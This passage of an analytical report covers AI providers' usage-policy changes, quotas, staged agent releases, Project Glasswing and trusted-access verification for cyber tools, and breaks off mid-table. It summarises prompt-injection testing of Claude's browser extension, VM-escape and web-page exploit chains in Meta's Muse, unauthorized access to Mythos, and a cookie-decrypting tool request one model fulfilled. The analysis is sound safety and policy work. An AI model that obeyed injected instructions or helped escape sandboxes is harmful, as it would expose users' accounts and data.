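Several services monitor companies' terms and send an alert when a page changes. One of them, ConductAtlas, took its first snapshot of OpenAI's usage policies on 11 May 2026 and had logged five changes by 29 July. OpenAI's own changelog lists the same number since January 2023. None of the changes ConductAtlas logged altered a rule. Four were to the page's language menu or header, including the one on 29 July (ConductAtlas, *OpenAI Usage Policies*, 2026). For the other, on 26 July, ConductAtlas reported identical text before and after.

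ConductAtlas publishes a hash of each version of a page, which is a fingerprint computed from the text that changes completely if a single character does. Hashes are therefore good evidence of whether a page changed between two dates. But a new language menu changes the hash just as a new ban on autonomous trading would, so counting hash changes overcounts policy changes, and somebody still has to read what changed.

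Another problem is that ConductAtlas recorded Anthropic's refusal to change its usage policy as a change to the policy. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) logs a high-severity change on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *Version History* (2026), the service first captured the document a week later, so it cannot have compared two versions of the text.

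When Anthropic revised its policy that autumn, ConductAtlas detected the change and marked it as important, but its account of the revision is unreliable. It presents the ban on developing weapons as new, although Anthropic had banned designing weapons since at least 2023. It lists throttling (slowing an account down) as a new penalty, although the older sentence it quotes already includes throttling. Its summary of the changes omits the change in wording from "learn" to "suspect". ConductAtlas states that no person read the page's overview of the policy, which a model wrote.

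Open Terms Archive, which also tracks companies' terms, has people write up the changes that matter. For example, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains a change in Anthropic's privacy policy and what users have to do about it. This approach produces fewer alerts and takes more work.

A tracker that flags changes as small as an edit to a page's language menu would probably also flag a changed rule. If such a tracker found no altered rule in OpenAI's policies between May and July 2026, OpenAI probably did not change one in those months. Trackers work well for detecting possible changes, but their counts include false alarms and so don't measure the number of policy revisions.

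### Notice periods

Providers have recently given customers about a month's notice of usage policy changes. Anthropic announced its 2025 revision 31 days before it took effect and its 2026 revision 35 days before. OpenAI gave at least 26 days in 2025 and 30 days in 2026. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) said the previous version would remain in effect until the new one began. Neither company's usage policy guarantees a minimum notice period, so customers who need one have to look for it in their contracts. Anthropic offers to email customers when it updates its policy, and OpenAI has a sign-up form for the same purpose.

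A month is plenty of time to edit an agent's instructions and may be enough to assign a manager to review its hiring recommendations, but it is a short time to change hardware. A warehouse whose robots relied on the model to keep to a safe speed had 35 days from Anthropic's announcement to install a controller that enforces the limit independently. Anthropic's policy does not allow a longer transition for equipment already in use. A firm that used both companies' models also had to meet two deadlines, 12 and 20 November.

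Customers can't safely skip the revisions that providers call clarifications. Cornelißen warns product teams that once a rule is explicit in the text, a client or their own legal department can cite it against them, even if the provider had always enforced it. A sensible routine is to compare the full texts after every announcement and rerun the check on each agent's consequential actions. Both companies' last two revisions took effect between mid-September and late November, so a firm can plan for this work in the autumn, but a firm that checked only then would have missed February's change to Anthropic's consumer terms.

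### Contracts and laws that refer to a policy

A contract can refer to whatever version of a policy is current, or it can include a dated copy. Carahsoft, which resells software to the US government, incorporates the current Usage Policy by reference in its customer terms for Anthropic's services. The contract with "Version 1.4" as an exhibit includes a dated copy, so both parties know which text they started from. At OpenAI's recent pace of revision, a three-year contract would span about three revisions. Whether each new version binds the customer depends on contract law.

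Legislators face the same choice with more at stake. If a state had passed a law in early 2024 requiring employers to follow their AI provider's usage policy when hiring, courts would have to decide which version of the policy counted. If they applied the version in force when the law passed, employers using Claude would still be under the 2023 ban on automated hiring decisions, which Anthropic dropped in June 2024. If they applied the current version, Anthropic would have changed those employers' legal duties three times since, relaxing them twice and tightening them once, without a legislative vote. Voluntary commitments have the same problem. Anthropic's public account of its commitments refers to a Usage Policy that it "regularly" updates, so a government relying on those commitments is partly relying on a text that may be different next year.

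A law would be safer if it stated the requirement itself, such as human review of hiring decisions, and left providers free to add stricter rules. It could also require providers to keep every dated version of their usage policies public, with the changes marked. Regulators could then see what Anthropic's policy contained before September 2023, and they would not have had to learn from a journalist that OpenAI had removed its ban on military use.

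## Setting rate limits, spending limits and subscription limits

Quotas limit how long an agent can run and how many agents can run at once, which the usage policies do not restrict. Every step an agent takes uses tokens and costs money, and an account can use only a limited amount of each. A customer who pays by the token through the API has limits per minute and per month. A subscriber who pays a flat fee has an allowance that runs out and refills, which at Anthropic happens every five hours and every week.

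### Limits per minute and per month

Under a rate limit, a customer's allowance refills steadily. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even if the total for the minute is within the limit. Anthropic sets separate limits for input and output tokens, while OpenAI sets a single limit for all tokens. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, its limits apply to organisations and projects, not individual users, so all of a firm's agents draw on the same allowance.

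OpenAI also restricts sudden growth in traffic. Once a customer's traffic reaches a million input tokens a minute, it should increase by no more than about 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer would need more than two hours to get from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute.

A monthly spending cap stops an agent, whereas a rate limit only slows it down. When an Anthropic customer reaches the cap, the API rejects every request until the first of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit sooner. Google also limits how much some accounts can spend in any ten-minute period, and in its lowest paid tier that limit is $10. An account that kept spending at that rate would reach its $250 monthly cap in a little over four hours.

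Customers can set lower caps for themselves, but usage can still exceed them. Google's *Billing* warns that agent sessions may run past a project's cap and that billing data can lag by about ten minutes.

None of the three companies lists a general API limit on the number of agents running at once. Anthropic comes closest with Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own infrastructure, which limits a customer to 300 requests a minute for creating sessions and similar objects. This restricts how quickly a customer can start agents, but it still allows up to 18,000 requests an hour.

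### How an account rises through the tiers

These were the standard paid tiers in late November 2026. The token limits are for OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Provider | Tier | How to qualify | Monthly cap | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Build | $5 in total credit purchases | $500 | 1,000,000 |
| OpenAI | Launch | $100 in total credit purchases | $5,000 | 4,000,000 |
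| OpenAI | Grow | $500 in total credit purchases | $200,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Anthropic | Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Anthropic | Build | The same | $1,000 | 1,500,000 input, 300,000 output |
| Anthropic | Scale | The same | $200,000 | 4,000,000 input, 800,000 output |
| Google | Tier 1 | A linked billing account | $250 | Shown only to the customer |
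| Google | Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days after first payment | $2,000 | Shown only to the customer |
| Google | Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days after first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | Shown only to the customer |

All three companies move accounts to higher tiers automatically. OpenAI lists no waiting period, so a firm that bought $500 of credit on its first day would apparently qualify for a tier that lets it spend $200,000 a month. Google makes customers wait and occasionally refuses an upgrade on other grounds. Anthropic may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it describes as part of preventing fraud and abuse. Anthropic also has a Custom tier with no monthly cap.

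The published criteria concern payment, time and account history. None of them asks what a customer's agents do or whether anyone oversees them.

### How many agents a tier allows

If an account may use L tokens a minute and each agent uses r, at most L/r agents can run at once. If the account may spend S dollars a month and an agent costs c dollars a day, the monthly budget covers S/c agent-days.

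The office-supplies agent sent about 5 million tokens over its 100-step run. At one step every 15 seconds, the run takes 25 minutes, so r is roughly 200,000 tokens a minute.

Estimates of c vary enormously. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who made heavy use of his own assistant, for coding and reviewing documents among other things, reports that it cost $25 to $50 a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that an agent running all day costs $1,000 to $5,000 a day, but doesn't show how it reached those figures. The low end is plausible. An agent using 200,000 tokens a minute uses 288 million a day, which would cost $864 at the $3 per million input tokens that The Next Web gives for Claude Sonnet 4.6, before any discount for repeated text.

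| | OpenAI Build | OpenAI Grow |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once, at 200,000 tokens a minute each | 5 | 200 |
| Agent-days a month, at $50 a day | 10 | 4,000 |
| Agent-days a month, at $1,000 a day | 0.5 | 200 |

One agent can run for days in the lowest paid tier if it works on and off, like the analyst's assistant. An agent that works nonstop at $1,000 a day would use up the month's budget in 12 hours. Both cost estimates come from people running Claude, but Anthropic's lowest and highest standard tiers have the same monthly caps as OpenAI's, so those tiers allow the same number of agent-days at both companies.

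A customer can stay within the rate limit and still reach the spending limit. A Build customer could run five nonstop agents at once, but only for about two and a half hours. A Grow customer could run 200 for a single day, or six for the whole month.

Anthropic's token limits are harder to convert into a number of agents because they exclude cached input, which is text that Anthropic has already processed and stored for reuse. Start allows 500,000 uncached input tokens a minute for Fable 5.2, enough for two of these agents if their software caches nothing. If it caches everything except the 1,000 new tokens in each step, each agent uses only 4,000 uncached tokens a minute, so the limit allows 125 agents, provided they stay within the output limit.

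### Anthropic's weekly limits

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits for Claude subscribers to the existing five-hour limits from 28 August. It expected the weekly limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* quotes an email in which the company blamed "advanced usage patterns like running Claude 24/7 in the background" for straining capacity. The company also complained of people sharing accounts and reselling access.

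Anthropic wrote of continuous use, "These uses are remarkable and we want to enable them", but added that one user had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model use on a $200 plan (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The size of the new allowance fits that explanation. Anthropic told subscribers to its top plan that most of them could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 a week, and 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could keep at least one Sonnet agent running day and night, but an Opus agent would use up its allowance on the first or second day. The limits mostly restricted running agents in parallel and using Opus.

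Many developers complained that Anthropic was punishing everyone for the behaviour of a few, though others accepted that it had little choice. Anyone who used up their allowance could continue at API prices.

### The dispute over OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people use through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and by the following April more than 135,000 copies were running, according to an estimate reported by The Next Web. Many ran on Claude subscriptions costing $20 to $200 a month.

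Subscriptions make money partly because most customers don't use all they have paid for. *Anthropic OpenClaw billing raises AI cost questions*, a trade-press article, compares them to gym memberships. An agent that runs around the clock can use much more of its subscription than most customers do, which makes that subscription less profitable.

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plan allowances to run outside agent software, beginning with OpenClaw. They could still run such software with Claude if they paid by use. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes an email from Anthropic saying that these tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee and discounts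 of up to 30% on further use.

Steinberger saw a different motive, accusing Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. His suspicion was reasonable, since he had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, and Claude Code remained part of the subscription. He and an investor tried to change Anthropic's mind and, by their account, got a week's delay. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), he also shared workarounds, and some users looked into running models on their own machines.

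Anthropic had a technical reason to treat outside software differently. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that Anthropic designed its own tools to reuse cached text, while OpenClaw and similar software often made the servers process the same text again. But Anthropic would still sell those users as much Claude as they would pay for, with a discount for bulk purchases. Charging more relieves a shortage of computers only by deterring some customers, so price was at least as important as capacity.

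Anthropic then changed course in May, announcing that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan and charged at API prices. Theo Browne, a developer with a large YouTube following, told users of several outside tools that this would cut their usage by a factor of 25. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* reports that Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due to take effect.

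The resulting policy is unclear. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that third-party apps, and Claude Code's non-interactive mode, still draw on subscription limits. OpenClaw's documentation describes running Claude through that mode, so its users seem to have regained most of what they lost in April, but users of other software have not. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, signed in to a Claude account through a coding agent called Pi in July and got a warning that Anthropic would charge for each token.

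Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* adds that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage". In October Anthropic also gave some plans a monthly API credit, this time without removing anything the plans already included.

### Capacity, price and safety

All three providers say their limits are partly meant to prevent abuse. OpenAI lists this purpose first, but its example is someone flooding the API to overload it, which mainly threatens the service. Some of OpenAI's advice to developers is closer to what people usually mean by safety. It suggests that they cap each user's volume, manually review anyone who exceeds the cap, and consider allowing only trusted customers to automate social media posting.

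Low limits for new accounts probably prevent some abuse. A fraudster with a new Anthropic account can spend at most $500 in the first month, which gives the company time to notice the fraud. However, people open several accounts to get around such limits.

Most of the other evidence suggests that capacity and price determine these limits. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, dropped the lower limits it had applied at peak hours and raised its API limits, although Claude had not become any safer to leave unattended. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the changes to its new computing capacity, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same on stage.

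Quotas have also grown as models have become better at working alone. In 2025 OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit in its lowest paid tier from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000, according to *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, a post on its developer forum. The equivalent limit for Astra is 1,000,000. Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits* (2025) lists a $5,000 monthly spending cap for Anthropic's Tier 4 that December. Scale now allows 40 times as much. Such rapid increases suggest that the companies are not using quotas to hold back autonomous agents.

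Anthropic itself now sells background use through its agent Claude Duet, which checks subscribers' connected accounts every few hours. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) reports that these checks count against subscribers' ordinary plan allowance.

Quotas set for commercial reasons can still slow a dangerous agent. But their safety benefit depends on a shortage of computing power, which providers are spending heavily to end.

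### What a limit on autonomy would measure

Token limits apply equally to harmless and harmful actions, so they barely restrict harm that takes few tokens. Suppose a fraudulent email takes 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At the Sonnet prices The Next Web gives, each email would cost 1.2 cents, so a $500 spending cap would allow more than 40,000 of them.

A provider could instead limit how long an agent can run without human input. It would have to distinguish a person's message from one that a script sends every hour, which is difficult through the API. The customer's software can also start a new conversation history at any point, so one long run looks like many short ones.

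Actions are easier to count, since the model's tool requests pass through the provider's servers. The provider would need to distinguish reading a web page from placing an order, and even then a program started by one request could send a thousand emails. The monthly message cap on ChatGPT agent applies to tasks rather than actions.

Parallel agents are the hardest to count from their requests alone, because two interleaved streams might come from two agents or from one that switches between jobs. A provider that hosts the agents knows how many are running, so Anthropic could cap simultaneous sessions more easily in Managed Agents than in its ordinary API.

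Suppose a provider combined these measures and limited new accounts to 24 hours without human input, 50 outside actions a day and three agents at once. The office-supplies agent could work as before if a manager checked in once a day. The fraudulent mailer would have to stop after 50 emails. By then it would have used 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows per minute.

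## Releasing agent features in stages

Quotas apply only once an account has a feature. In a staged release, a provider opens a new agent to a small group and then widens access in steps. OpenAI released Dots, its personal agents, this way. Subscribers to its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, got them on 29 September 2026, while a small firm on the $20 Plus plan had to wait until 2 December.

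### How a staged release works

A provider with a new shopping agent might proceed like this:

1. Choose the first users, such as staff, subscribers to an expensive plan, volunteers from a waitlist or selected organisations.
2. Limit the countries, plans or number of accounts.
3. Watch for failures, such as unwanted purchases, leaks of private data and successful attacks.
4. Decide what results would justify adding more users, preferably before the first ones start.
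5. Widen access, keep it where it is or withdraw the agent.

Meta took several such steps before launching its personal agent, Muse. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the company's staff had used the agent since early 2026. Meta also ran its own attacks on the agent and paid a closed group of outside researchers to report flaws. On launch day, it opened that reward programme to anyone, with payments of up to $300,000.

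The size of the first group limits what a provider can learn. If a fault affects each user with probability p during the trial, the chance that at least one of n users encounters it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A trial with 1,000 users has a 63% chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in 1,000. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 3,000 users. If 1,000 users finish the trial without a problem, the provider can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the fault could still affect up to 7,500 of 2.5 million users.

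The formula assumes that users run into faults by chance, but attackers choose when to act. Criminals have little reason to attack an agent with only 1,000 users, so a small preview will probably underestimate attacks unless the provider pays people to attempt them.

Providers are usually vague about the conditions in step 4. A condition such as "when the product is ready" is much harder for an outsider to check than "no unfixed flaw that gives an attacker control of an account, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeding in a published test".

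The names of the stages are also a poor guide to how widely a feature is available. Anthropic called its computer-use tool a beta in October 2024, but any developer with API access could use it from the first day. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes a "research preview" that covered all of OpenAI's business and education plans. On the larger of those plans, the customer's administrators had to turn the feature on, so each customer could stage the release further among its staff.

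### From first preview to broad access

The table shows the number of days from a feature's first release outside the company until an ordinary customer in the US could use it. For subscription products, an ordinary customer is someone on a plan costing about $20 a month or less.

| Feature | First release | First users | Broad access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer-use tool | 22 October 2024 | Any API developer | Same day, for developers | 0 |
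| Google's Project Mariner, a browser agent | 11 December 2024 | Selected testers, then subscribers at $250 a month from May 2025 | 28 January 2026, as "auto browse" in Chrome | 413 |
| OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent | 23 January 2025 | US subscribers at $200 a month | 17 July 2025, within ChatGPT agent | 175 |
| OpenAI's Codex in ChatGPT | 16 May 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise plans | 3 June 2025 | 18 |
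| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | US Pro, Plus and Team plans | At launch | 0 |
| Claude's browser extension | 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan, which starts at $100 a month | 18 December 2025 | 114 |
| ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks | July 2026 | All plans on desktop; Pro, Enterprise and Edu first on the web | At launch, on desktop | 0 |
| Meta's Muse | 8 September 2026 | Adults in the US | Same day | 0 |
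| OpenAI's Dots | 29 September 2026 | Pro and Business Premium plans | 2 December 2026 | 64 |

The longest waits have disappeared. Project Mariner took 413 days and Operator took 175, but both started before February 2025, and none of the three launches from 2026 took longer than 64 days. Short waits are not new, however, since Codex took 18 days in 2025. These figures also depend on what counts as a new product. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent for Pro, Plus and Team Subscribers* describes ChatGPT agent as a merger of Operator with OpenAI's research tool, so its launch could count as either an immediate broad release or the end of Operator's long preview.

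Nine launches are too few to establish a trend, and a shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean a company took less care. Mariner and Operator were their companies' first public browser agents, and by 2026 both companies had more than a year's experience of how such agents fail.

Customers outside the US often wait longer. OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area and Switzerland from the launch of ChatGPT agent, and excluded both and the UK from the launch of Dots. It opened Dots to all three on 2 December. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced Muse's arrival in the EU on 7 December, 90 days after the US launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, suggests that strict privacy laws may explain the Dots delay. If so, these delays had more to do with how the agents handle personal data than with whether they act safely.

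### Safety, capacity and marketing

A provider may limit access to an agent because it could do harm, because it costs too much to run, or because exclusivity helps sell an expensive plan. Companies tend to cite potential harm most readily, but what changed just before they widened access is better evidence of why they had limited it.

The safety reason for a staged release is clearest for Claude's browser extension, which Anthropic limited to 1,000 users in its pilot. Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension against web pages and emails containing hidden malicious instructions, and 11.2% of the attacks worked even with its safeguards on.

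Capacity was probably the main limit on releasing Dots. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, and *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, as calling the agents "compute heavy". Fry said a wide release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then started sending some tasks to cheaper models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. About two weeks after releasing GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI opened Dots to the $20 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also credited its Pro users with helping to make Dots more reliable, but described specific improvements only in cost and efficiency.

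OpenAI launched its Dots agents less than a day after delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra instead.

The order in which OpenAI released ChatGPT Work also suggests that it staged the release because of capacity or logistics. Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers got it first on the web and on phones, with Plus and Business to follow within days. But The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reports that everyone, including free users, could use the desktop version immediately. OpenAI probably wouldn't have allowed that if it had thought free users couldn't safely run the agent.

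SpaceX took the opposite approach with its assistant, Grok Bot, releasing it in August 2026 and tightening its limits afterwards. Elon Musk said that its running costs were "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and users began to reach their limits sooner. Anthropic also offered wider access at first when it released its Fable 5 model in June 2026. VKTR, a trade publication, reports that subscribers were to get the model at no extra cost for two weeks and then pay for usage credits. This schedule makes sense as a free trial, but a safety measure would restrict access first and widen it later.

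### Whether previews catch faults in time

The best evidence for staging comes from before Muse's launch. Each Muse agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep it away from Meta's own systems. In *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, Koebler (2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several ways out of the virtual machine in the weeks before release. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. If Meta had skipped its internal stage, millions of people might have had access to an agent with that flaw.

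But Meta began its push to fix the flaws only on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch. An internal post described the push as lasting a "handful of weeks and weekends". An anonymous source at the company told Koebler that staff had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid a delay. Meta said it was proud of its work on making Muse safe. The stage exposed a serious fault, but Meta apparently did not delay the launch because of it.

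Outside researchers continued to find problems after the launch. On 17 September Meta released a Mac version, and four days later the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw that let malware already on the computer take over the agent. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Muse 2.5 million times by then, counting all versions. Meta fixed the flaw within a day. News emerged the same week of another flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine (Reuters, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found*, 2026). In late November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a chain of flaws that an attacker could exploit with one malicious web page.

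A limited public preview would probably have caught the Mac flaw, since Wardle needed at most four days to find it. It might not have caught the chain of flaws, which became public 11 weeks after launch, after a preview as long as Dots's would have ended. Previews are therefore most useful for faults that a motivated researcher can find quickly. They also need such researchers in the first group of users, which a $100 subscription does not ensure.

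There is less public evidence that paying customers find dangerous faults during a preview. OpenAI has not named any fault that its Pro users found in Dots. Some of its checks took place before release and did not depend on customers. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mention extensive penetration testing (attempts to break in) of the service that lets people text their Dots. Companies have little reason to publicise faults they fixed quietly, so customers may well find more faults in previews than outsiders know about.

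### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of offering it by subscription. The model could find and exploit software flaws with little or no human help. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to have the model before attackers had anything similar.

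Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as looking for flaws in their own systems, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days.

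The company did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It said it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, and it aimed to release models of similar ability to Mythos Preview once the safeguards were good enough.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model regularly, despite the restriction, since the day of the announcement. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was hosted. They had reportedly not used it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

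The formula for finding faults also applies to leaks. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. A larger preview exposes more faults but is also more likely to leak. In this case the outsiders seem to have got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, so a provider should count its contractors as well as its partners among those with access.

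According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But finding flaws protects users only once they are repaired, and maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives a rate of 6%, based on 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws. Anthropic had already addressed this kind of criticism, noting that most reports were recent and that some volunteer maintainers had asked it to slow down.

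In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move". He disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". The project certainly brought Anthropic publicity, but reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, confirmed 91% of the findings they checked as genuine flaws, though only 62% as serious ones. They had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated as serious. The checks do not show whether another model would have found as many.

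On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

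The condition for public release was much less specific. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and which, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the first Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic finished the safeguards that week or decided that less robust ones would do.

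The partners' 63-day head start was long enough to repair many flaws, since a serious one took two weeks to patch on average. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched 18 days before the public release.

The preview did not lead to full access for everyone. Existing partners got a separate model, Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. A government order soon interrupted access to both new models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets it with safeguards that block or limit risky work, while vetted organisations can apply for the version with fewer restrictions. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a permanent verification programme, turning a release stage into an access tier.

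### Competition and price

One objection to relying on staged release is that competitors can force a company to hurry. Meta's launch of Muse supports this. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*), so a delay would have been expensive, and OpenAI launched a rival three weeks later.

Competition doesn't always speed up releases, though. OpenAI kept Dots on its more expensive plans for nine weeks while Muse was available to any adult in the US, and it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra even though rivals were close behind. Limited computing capacity may have been a bigger reason than caution for restricting Dots. If so, such pauses will get shorter as computing becomes cheaper, just as quotas will loosen.

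A long preview of a dangerous capability also becomes less useful once rivals have the same capability. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. After that, restricting its own model would do little to stop attackers. The value of a stage therefore depends on what people do during it, which for Glasswing meant patching software. A provider could reasonably widen access once the software is patched, rather than on a set date.

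Willingness to pay a high price is a poor measure of whether a user can be trusted with an agent. People who pay $100 a month for one want to use it heavily, and may connect it to more of their accounts than a casual user would. A fraudster can easily afford the fee. A high price keeps the first group small, which limits the damage from accidental faults, and it probably attracts enthusiasts who report problems. But a provider could keep the group just as small by drawing names from a waitlist open to users on all its plans, and the group would be more typical of its users.

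Neither method is adequate for a model that can break into other people's computers. Releasing an agent to a tenth as many users leads to roughly a tenth as many minor mistakes, such as buying the wrong printer paper. But a single malicious user of Mythos could do enormous damage, so Anthropic had to know who its users were.

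## Verifying users before granting restricted capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted-access programmes that give approved users capabilities or relaxed safeguards that ordinary accounts lack. Their main programmes cover cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals often make the same requests. Either might ask for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how four set-ups responded to that request. Three refused, including two open only to approved users. The fourth, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, complied. OpenAI can't tell from the wording who should get such a tool, so it checks the person or organisation asking.

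### Getting into Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity tools, in May 2026, as CyberScoop reported. The access scheme attached to it was formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. Since August it has had two approved tiers: Blue for common defensive work, and Red for more aggressive testing and research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI takes them through the following steps:

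1. The applicant buys an eligible plan and turns on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. For Daybreak, one of them has to be a physical security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps.
2. Only then can the applicant start the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. An outside company, Persona, runs the process.
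3. OpenAI reviews the application. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.
4. The approved user switches Daybreak on before making a request. In the Codex app the switch is off by default.

Organisations have a separate route, in which an administrator submits one application and OpenAI may verify the organisation as a whole instead of each employee. After approval, an owner must still turn Daybreak on for a particular API project or group of users. The customer's software must then specify Daybreak in the request, so an approved company's other agents keep the standard safeguards. Customers can pay for a higher rate limit, but OpenAI warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak.

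The ID check links the account to a real person, and the hardware key protects the account afterwards. A criminal who tricks an approved researcher into revealing a password still can't sign in without the key. OpenAI rejects passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager because it wants a credential that nobody can copy off the device. Neither the ID check nor the key stops an approved researcher from misusing the model or passing on what it produces.

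### What Blue and Red unlock

By early December 2026, the tiers worked like this:

| Models | Standard account | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
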